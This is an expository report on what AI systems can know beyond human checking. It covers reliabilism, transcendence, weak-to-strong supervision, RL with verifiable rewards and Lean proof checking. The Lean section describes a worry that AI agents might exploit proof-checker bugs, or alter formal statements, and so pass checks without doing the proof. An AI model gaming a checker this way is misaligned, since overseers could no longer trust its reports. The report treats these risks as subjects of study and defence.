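# What AI Systems Can Know Beyond Human Checking, and What They Can Know About Themselves

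## What would it mean for an AI system to know something that nobody can check?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Such programs now give answers that their users could not have worked out. This raises the questions of whether such a system can know things that its makers cannot check, and how much it can know about its own workings and reliability.

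How hard an answer is to check depends on the question. A person looking for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 would need 169 divisions to find one of them by trying the prime numbers in order. If an AI system answers 1,009 and 1,013, the person can check that with a single multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of similar length, no publicly known method finds the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second. The multiplication gives the same result however the system found the factors, so nobody has to trust the system.

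Now suppose the same system gives the year of an obscure battle and adds that it was guessing. Anyone can check the year in a reference book, but that won't show whether the system was guessing, because guesses are sometimes right. Whether it was guessing depends on what happened inside the system, which only the system seems to have been in a position to judge.

### How a language model gets its answers

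Developers make a language model in stages, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, lay out in textbook form. The longest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text running to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity that this training maximizes as

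$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $P$ is the probability that the model gave it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how it computes. The sum goes up whenever the model puts more probability on the token that in fact came next. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. A model gains as much by predicting a popular error as by predicting a fact, and it picks up accurate information only insofar as accurate information helps to predict what people wrote.

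Developers then train the model further, first on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The two main methods differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's output $o$ with a reference answer $a$ and returns a reward $r = V(o, a)$, for instance +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The program can also run the model's code against a set of tests. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), this second method has become the usual one wherever ground truth (correct answers to score against) is available, as in mathematics and coding.

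If a program checks a model's answer against a stored one, somebody must already have the answer. But if the program checks by multiplying two factors together or running a piece of code, training can reward the model for finding something nobody knew. Where neither kind of check is possible, developers largely fall back on human preferences, and training then favors the answers that people rate highly, which may or may not be right.

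While a trained model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the list that the earlier layers have built up, computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Anyone with the model's files can record all these numbers, but interpreting them is much harder. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. But as van Duijn and colleagues point out, finding a property in a layer with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

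### Five situations of checking

Verifying an answer means establishing that it is right without relying on trust in the system that gave it. Someone trying to do this may be in any of five situations.

1. The answer is easy to check once someone has it. Factorizations belong here, and so do filled-in Sudoku grids.
2. A machine can check the answer but no person can follow it. A formal proof is a proof in a language that lets a computer program check every step, and it can run to millions of lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, might take this form. People would still have to trust the checking program, and they would have to be sure that the formal statement says what they think it says.
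3. Only an experiment or later events can settle it. A system may predict that a molecule will bind to a protein, or put the chance of a recession next year at 70 percent. The second prediction is awkward even after the year is over, since a good forecaster should miss three such calls in ten.
4. Only judges weaker than the system can assess it. No test captures everything that matters in the redesign of a large program or the strategy for a lawsuit. A reviewer will catch some errors and miss those that take more skill to see than she has.
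5. No check exists. The remark about guessing is in this position, unless somebody finds a way to tell from the activations what the system was doing.

A question can move up the list when someone invents a better tool for checking it. If a system was right nearly every time anyone could check, ordinary induction gives us some reason to think it is also right where nobody can. But questions that are easy to check automatically are an unrepresentative sample, because they are also the questions on which developers could train the system to be right.

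### Reliable without knowing why

Suppose that a system is right about something nobody can check. Whether it *knows* the thing depends on what knowledge is. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that this is not quite enough. For example, someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but seems only to have been lucky.

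Reliabilism judges a belief by how it was formed. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified if the process that caused it yields mostly true beliefs. Perception and good reasoning meet this standard, unlike wishful thinking. The pro­portion that must be true is left vague, but it is surely well above half. Knowledge is then, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process. David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer. This kind of account suits machines because it doesn't require the knower to be able to give reasons.

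A reliability account of knowledge needs a way to decide which process to assess. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time in arithmetic and 60 percent of the time on case law. When it answers a sum, we could describe the process as "doing arithmetic" or as "answering questions", and whether the answer counts as knowledge may depend on which description we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution.

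Internalists have the deeper objection that a knower must have some grasp, from her own point of view, of why her belief is likely to be true. Keith Lehrer, quoted in UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, says that on the rival view the right relation to the world is enough for knowledge "without our having any idea of that relationship". Two thought experiments are meant to show that this relation is not enough.

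Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. The belief that the President is in New York comes to him, and it is true. BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in holding it, since as far as Norman can tell it is no better than a hunch. In Lehrer's case, a surgeon implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that accurately measures the temperature and causes him to think of it. Truetemp never finds out about the device. His thoughts about the temperature slightly puzzle him, but he accepts them without ever checking a thermometer. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer says he surely does not know this.

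Many readers agree, and the reaction is not obviously a fluke. Swain and colleagues reported in 2008 that lay people's verdicts on Truetemp shifted with the story they had read just before, but *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to replicate that. Goldman himself shares the intuition but tries to explain it away. He proposes that people judge a belief by comparing its source with familiar good and bad sources, so they give no credit to a source that is reliable but very strange. Nagel argues in *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012) that this explanation is incomplete, because people should have no verdict on a source that resembles nothing familiar, yet they have a negative one.

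Nagel replies that Truetemp is not reliable. The device makes him think of a temperature, but he still has to accept the thought, and accepting whatever odd thought turns up is a bad way to form beliefs, even if the surgeon has arranged for a run of true ones. If Nagel is right, a language model can have the same problem. Part of it may compute chemistry very accurately, but if the model states the results as fluently as it states things it has made up, its way of producing statements is a poor one.

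In another respect, a model is better off than Truetemp. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* attributes his failing partly to never having acquired a skill through instruction or practice. A language model has had an enormous amount of corrected practice, at least on questions where correction was possible. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, complains that the Truetemp story is underdescribed and so leads readers to make mistaken assumptions about his situation.

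We can add to Lehrer's case a bystander who hears Truetemp announce that it is 104 degrees. Truetemp may or may not know this, but the bystander has no reason to believe him until somebody has compared his announcements with a thermometer. People who use AI systems are in the bystander's position. Even if a system needs only to be reliable in order to know something, its users need evidence that it is reliable, so the internalist's demand applies to them.

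### Do language models believe anything?

All of these accounts assume that the knower has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that language models do. A model asked for the capital of France will answer correctly, so it is natural to say that it knows the capital is Paris. Knowing something requires believing it, so the model has beliefs.

Murray Shanahan, a leading doubter, argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering program with a language model at its core does not, properly speaking, have beliefs and does not "really" know what it tells people. On his account, the model generates likely continuations of text without understanding what the questioner wants to know. Anyone who accepts this, and also accepts that knowing requires believing, can reverse the first argument and conclude that the model has no knowledge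 because it has no beliefs. The defender's case therefore depends on the premise that models know things, which is supported mostly by how people talk. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticizes attempts to debunk the idea that machines have minds, concedes that such talk should not do much to persuade a sceptic, since everyone who talks this way could be mistaken.

The two sides are closer than they sound. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model. He objects to crediting a completely passive thing with beliefs, because he thinks belief is tied to behavior, and he had already allowed that the idea at least makes sense for a larger system around the model. The defenders grant that a state can represent the world without being a belief, and that belief has a special standard of correctness, which is truth.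 Pretraining instead uses what people wrote as its standard.

Part of this question can be tested experimentally. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions were useful for highly capable models, and they generally improved as models became more capable. One can accept this result without accepting that the models have minds.

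From here on, this report uses "know" in a thinner sense that leaves the dispute open. A system knows something when it carries accurate information about it and can use that information. It carries information about a fact only if its state would tend to have been different had the fact been different, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The condition about use excludes encyclopedias, which *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) would describe as containing knowledge "to us". It also excludes a property that a probe can find but that plays no part in what the model does. Latent knowledge, which a model holds and uses internally whether or not it reports it, counts. The system also doesn't have to be well calibrated, so its stated confidence need not match the share of its answers that turn out right.

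### Knowing oneself

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, abilities or reasons. A chatbot that correctly describes itself as a language model may just be repeating what its developers trained it to say. Introspection is the narrower case in which a model forms a correct self-report *because of* the internal state it reports, and not by inference from public evidence. If a system answers a question about an obscure battle and adds that it was guessing, the remark is introspective if the system made it because it was guessing, but not if it adds such a remark to every answer about obscure battles.

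A system has privileged access if it can learn about itself in a way that an equally capable outside observer cannot. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether language models have a kind of access to themselves that an observer with the same behavioral data lacks. The observer must be equally capable because a strong model may describe its own habits better than a weak observer does simply by being better at describing habits.

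An AI system that knows a great deal about the world may know little about itself. Pretraining text covers plenty of chemistry and history, but people wrote most of it before the network existed, and hardly any of it describes that network's activations. Automatic checks can reward a correct sum regardless of how the model arrived at it. A model could therefore multiply correctly by some method of its own and, when asked, describe the method that schoolchildren learn. A model can also know something about itself while lacking knowledge of the world. For example, it might accurately recognize that it doesn't know when a battle took place. Truetemp gets the temperature right because of a device in his head that he knows nothing about. If he had the surgeon's blueprints but the device's sensor were broken, he would understand the device and get the temperature wrong.

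## How can a system outdo the people it learned from?

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote, so some people doubt that it could ever know more than humans do. One objection is that an imitator can at best match whoever it imitates. Another is that a model only recombines what is already in its data, and that processing data adds no information.

The claim about information has an exact form, known as the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the training data, and $M$ a model that developers made from $D$ alone. Then

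$$I(M; W) \le I(D; W)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is a theorem, and it does rule some things out. If no surviving text bears on who won a battle, a model trained only on text cannot know who won it.

But the inequality measures what the data imply, even if nobody has worked it out. The number 1,022,117 already fixes its two factors, so by this measure writing down 1,009 and 1,013 adds nothing, although finding them still requires doing the divisions. In the same way, the axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem that mathematicians have proved from them. Computation makes such implications explicit, and the result can be new to everyone who supplied the data. This can fairly be called recombination, but so can most of mathematics.

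The inequality also doesn't apply to a model that learns from something besides $D$. If developers train a model against a checker, the model also learns from the checker's verdicts. A laboratory test of whether a molecule binds to a protein may produce a result that no text contained or implied. A program that checks factorizations only works out what arithmetic implies, but its verdicts are still new to the model.

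### Taking a vote among experts

The objection about imitators has a proof as well, on certain assumptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine $k$ experts who respond to an input $x$, such as a chess position, with an output $y$, such as a move. Expert $i$ chooses each output with probability $f_i(y|x)$. A model that imitates the whole group perfectly gives each output its average probability:

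$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Drawing a move from this average is the same as picking an expert at random and playing that expert's move. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. Transcendence means that a model trained to imitate a group scores higher than every member of it, so a perfect imitator that draws its moves this way never achieves it.

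However, changing how a model picks its output can be enough for it to outdo the people it learned from. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At temperature 1, the model picks each output with the probability it has learned. Lower temperatures favor the most likely output, and near zero the model picks it almost every time. Suppose four out of five experts answer "yes" to a question and one answers "no". A perfect imitator gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent, so at temperature 1 it answers "no" 20 percent of the time. Near temperature zero it almost always answers "yes", which is the answer the five experts would reach by majority vote.

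A majority can be much better than its members. If five experts answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

or about 84 percent. With 101 such experts, the majority would almost never be wrong. All of this depends on the experts making different mistakes. If all five learned the same error from the same textbook, they will vote for it five to nil, and a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. If they are all right on the same 70 percent of questions, then so is the majority, and the vote gains nothing.

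Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in chess. They trained small transformers on the moves of human games played on Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The models never received the rules or a view of the board, and a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The researchers rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

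Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's evaluation, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We should expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder and different players blunder in different places.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model that failed had training data that were not diverse enough. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays something like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a player rated 2000 who makes random slips. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose. The chess results fit this explanation, but there were only three datasets, and skill changed along with variety, so the results can't show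 that variety made the difference. A player rated 1500 is also still an ordinary amateur, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Knowledge that no single person has

The proof about perfect imitators assumed that every expert is equally likely to respond to every input, but real people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 percent of legal questions and 50 percent of medical ones, and a doctor the other way round. Each averages 70 percent over the two subjects. If the lawyer writes 90 percent of the text about law and the doctor writes the rest, and the reverse holds for medicine, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86$ percent of the time in both subjects, so its average is higher than either expert's.

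Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, where independent errors cancel out as in the chess experiment, and from skill generalization, where a model answers a question that none of its sources could answer. For selection with two experts $a$ and $b$, they show that transcendence requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

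where $r_x$ is how well an expert does on question $x$, and $g$ is the share of the text on that question that comes from each expert. In other words, whoever is better on a question must tend to write more about it.

To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues made up a large set of facts about fictional entities, so that no model could have been trained on them before. They gave simulated experts different mixtures of right and wrong beliefs, generated paragraphs from those beliefs, and trained a small language model on the paragraphs. For denoising, they used 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right. The model got over 80 percent right at temperature 0, but only about 20 percent at temperature 1. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but they gave different wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common one.

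In the selection experiments, each expert was right about 1 or 10 percent of the facts. The model still came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly stuck to their own subjects. This can work even if everyone outside a subject shares the same misconception about it. But the experts must write more on the subject than other people do, and they presumably don't on many subjects.

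Generalization was harder. Suppose one person knows who wrote a novel, and another knows where that author was born but has never heard of the novel. Neither can say where the author of the novel was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that some expert knew, and then asked it to combine facts known by different experts. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts based on which entities tend to appear together. When they let the model write out the intermediate step (in this example, the author's name), it got more than 60 percent right.

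This is a simple case of recombination, and it produced correct answers that no expert had. But the model knew nearly all the individual facts and still failed about two thirds of the time when it had to combine them without writing anything down. So a model can have everything it needs for an answer and still not give it. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

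### Why a strong student doesn't just copy a weak teacher

Denoising needs many teachers with different faults, but a single faulty teacher can be enough if the student has abilities of its own. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker teacher's faulty answers becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

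They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the teacher to this ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

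$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 78 percent, the PGR is $18/30 = 0.6$. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now old, and the results varied widely by task. On 22 language classification datasets, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This is the least encouraging result for anyone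 who hopes human feedback will be enough to train superhuman systems, because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this kind of prediction.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these numbers by adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, including when it disagrees with the teacher. This did not help in every setting, but on the language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

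A student can outdo its teacher because it has already acquired most of the relevant abilities in pretraining, so the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which ability to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60 percent accuracy that reaches 75 percent after training on the labels of a teacher with 70 percent. This gain is easier to explain if the two models have different knowledge. It also fits with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although training pushed all of them to agree.

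Burns and colleagues point out that the experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be, because the student's pretraining data included text by people who could do these tasks well. A system that has to learn something no person can do won't have that help.

### A bound on the student's error

Theorists have since tried to say when a student will beat its teacher. One line of work arrives at an inequality which Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write, in effect, as

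$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{Misfit} + \epsilon$$

The misfit measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's, and $\epsilon$ is a residual. So if the residual is small, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least about the size of the misfit.

Geometrically, each model's answers to all possible questions are a point in space, the truth is another point, and a model's error is its squared distance from the truth. Suppose the student can reach the truth but not the teacher's answers. Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the teacher. If the reachable points form a flat surface, then truth, student and teacher form a right triangle, with the right angle at the student. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality with no residual. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 25 and the misfit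 between student and teacher is 16, the student's squared error is 9. The student does not copy the part of the teacher's error that it cannot express.

Disagreeing with a teacher does not by itself make a student better. A student that answered at random would also have a large misfit, but its residual would be large too, so the inequality would not guarantee any improvement. Earlier versions of the inequality gave no formula for the residual and assumed that the student's reachable points form a convex set, which typically isn't true of modern classifiers. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and derive an explicit residual, which is zero when the student's answers match the average answers of all the teachers that could have produced such a student. This resembles the voting explanation, because averaging over possible teachers removes the errors peculiar to any one of them.

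Researchers have also recently studied why a student may not learn its teacher's errors even when it is able to express them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple image-like task with easy and hard clues. The task is like recognizing dogs when faces are easy to learn and tails are hard. The teacher can only use faces, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. But it correctly labels the many pictures that show both, and a student that can detect tails learns from these what tails mean. The student then gets the tail-only pictures right. With plenty of data, this happens early in training. If training continues until the student fits every one of the teacher's labels, it also learns the wrong guesses, and its error rises to near the teacher's.

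*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out how much stopping early can achieve in another simple type of network. On a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error can fall to about the square of the teacher's, but never below it. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's can fall to around 0.01. Without early stopping, the student in this model reproduces the teacher. These results rest partly on an unproven assumption, which simulations support.

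A student can outdo its teacher without being the stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that are both linear regressions, with the same capacity and training rule and no early stopping for the student. The student can still beat the teacher, but only for certain numbers of teacher-labeled examples. With too few, it learns too little, while too many give it enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors. In between, it doesn't have enough examples to copy the teacher exactly, and what it loses can be more noise than signal.

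These models are far simpler than a language model, so I wouldn't expect their exact thresholds to carry over.

Training the student for too long does seem to be a danger. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall during its first pass through the data. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

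Without correct answers to check against, it is hard to stop at the right moment or to tell whether the student has improved at all. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two worlds that have the same inputs, teachers and students and differ only in their correct answers. One of the students does better than its teacher in one world and worse in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can show which world we are in. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell, provided someone has them.

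### Learning from a checker

A system can also learn without human examples to imitate. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the rules of each game determining who had won. It became far stronger than the best existing chess programs, and grandmasters have since learned new concepts from it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies a similar idea to language models, but a program that checks answers takes the place of the rules of a game. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only brings out old ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model's pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it has a chance $p$ of solving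 a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model (one that has had only pretraining) solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80 percent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

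Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. (For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already received some other training.) On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

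With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read through the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems they had solved. In one set of 25, the base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but did not give them fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

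*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because none of its attempts earns a reward. The problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. AlphaZero had less of this difficulty because its opponent was always about as good as it was, and even a beginner wins some games against another beginner.

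The reply is that a model can build up to hard problems from easier ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already sometimes do, which lets it construct long solutions the base model did not have. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it will complete the solution 36 percent of the time. The paper also cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar claim for training on problems in a planned order.

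*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result, so we can't conclude much from their findings about the largest systems of 2026. The dispute is also partly about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random would solve every problem given astronomically many attempts, so the number of attempts allowed has to matter.

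It also matters whether anyone can recognize the right answer. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and cannot tell that attempt from the other 255. With a checker, a user can run the model 256 times and keep whatever passes. Without one, the right answer is of no use to her, and a model that is right on most attempts is a great improvement, even if the base model could in some sense already solve the problem. But pass@k cannot show whether training on checkable problems produces that improvement on uncheckable ones, because calculating pass@k requires checking the attempts.

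## Can people know that a proof is right when none of them can follow it?

Mathematicians can check their arguments more strictly than anyone else because they can write them as formal proofs. They began relying on computers long before language models existed, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone can know something from a proof that nobody can read.

### A proof too long to survey

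According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth color and considered the smallest of these. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that each arrangement would allow the map to be reduced to a smaller one whose four-coloring extends to the original. The smaller map must have a four-coloring because it is smaller than the smallest exception, so the original has one too, contradicting the assumption that it needs a fifth color. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

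The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changes what mathematical knowledge is. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read all of it and see that each step follows. Appel and Haken's proof has a gap, filled by a report that a machine ran a program and got a certain result. Tymoczko thought this report was like that of an experiment. It could be wrong because of a fault in the wiring, so anyone who accepts the theorem accepts some mathematics on empirical grounds.

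Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that the others can follow. Later his arguments get too long, so he just announces results, and his colleagues start to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko held that "by computer" is the same kind of step, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

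Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is one, and that being surveyable is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a computer extends our ability to check, much as pencil and paper do. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on empirical assumptions. Anyone who trusts a long calculation, for example, assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes.

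These replies seem right that a proof does not become an experiment just because it is long. But they do not refute Tymoczko's practical point that readers need evidence about whatever did the checking. Simon also resembles a modern AI system more than he resembles the computer of 1976, which only worked through a list that people had given it. The way to avoid trusting Simon is to make him write out every step and have something else check each one.

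### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for doing this. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians soon took it up. In Lean, a proof of "if $P$ then $Q$" is a function that turns any proof of $P$ into a proof of $Q$. Given such a function $f$ and a proof $p$ of $P$, applying one to the other gives a proof of $Q$:

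$$f : P \to Q, \qquad p : P \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad f(p) : Q$$

To check this step, a program only has to confirm that $p$ is a proof of $P$. A long proof consists of a great many such steps, nested inside one another. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks them. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the lecture notes *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether it came from insight or trial and error.

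Every proof starts from axioms, and a Lean command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same when they are equivalent in some chosen respect. The list also shows whether an author has assumed anything extra or left a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry".

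The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do this unless somebody told it to. The usual protection is to export the proof as plain data and run it through several kernels written by different people. If three kernels each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a certain false proof, and their flaws were independent, the chance of all three passing it would be 1 in a billion.

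But as with a vote among experts, this works only if the kernels make different mistakes. They all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would get past all of them. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. People must still trust the hardware and whatever checked that formal proof, but that is far less to trust than the system that found the theorem.

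### What a checked proof leaves open

When a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it may not be the statement people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but makes a mistake in a definition so that no number counts as even. The formal statement is then true because it applies to no numbers, and a kernel will accept a very short proof of it. The risk is greater when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because it can make the proof easier by changing the statement. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof.

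A checked proof also doesn't show that an English version of the argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. Let

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

The polynomial $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was given a faulty argument for this claim and asked to write it in Lean. The argument relies on factoring $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and on both factors being nonnegative. That factorization is wrong (at $x=0$ it gives −1, but $p(0)$ is 1), and $x-1$ is negative when $x < 1$. The model used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken, even though the claim is true.

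### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a proof appeared that was far longer than Appel and Haken's and had no readable version at all. It concerned the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a standard estimate by more than a constant times $\sqrt{x}\log x$.

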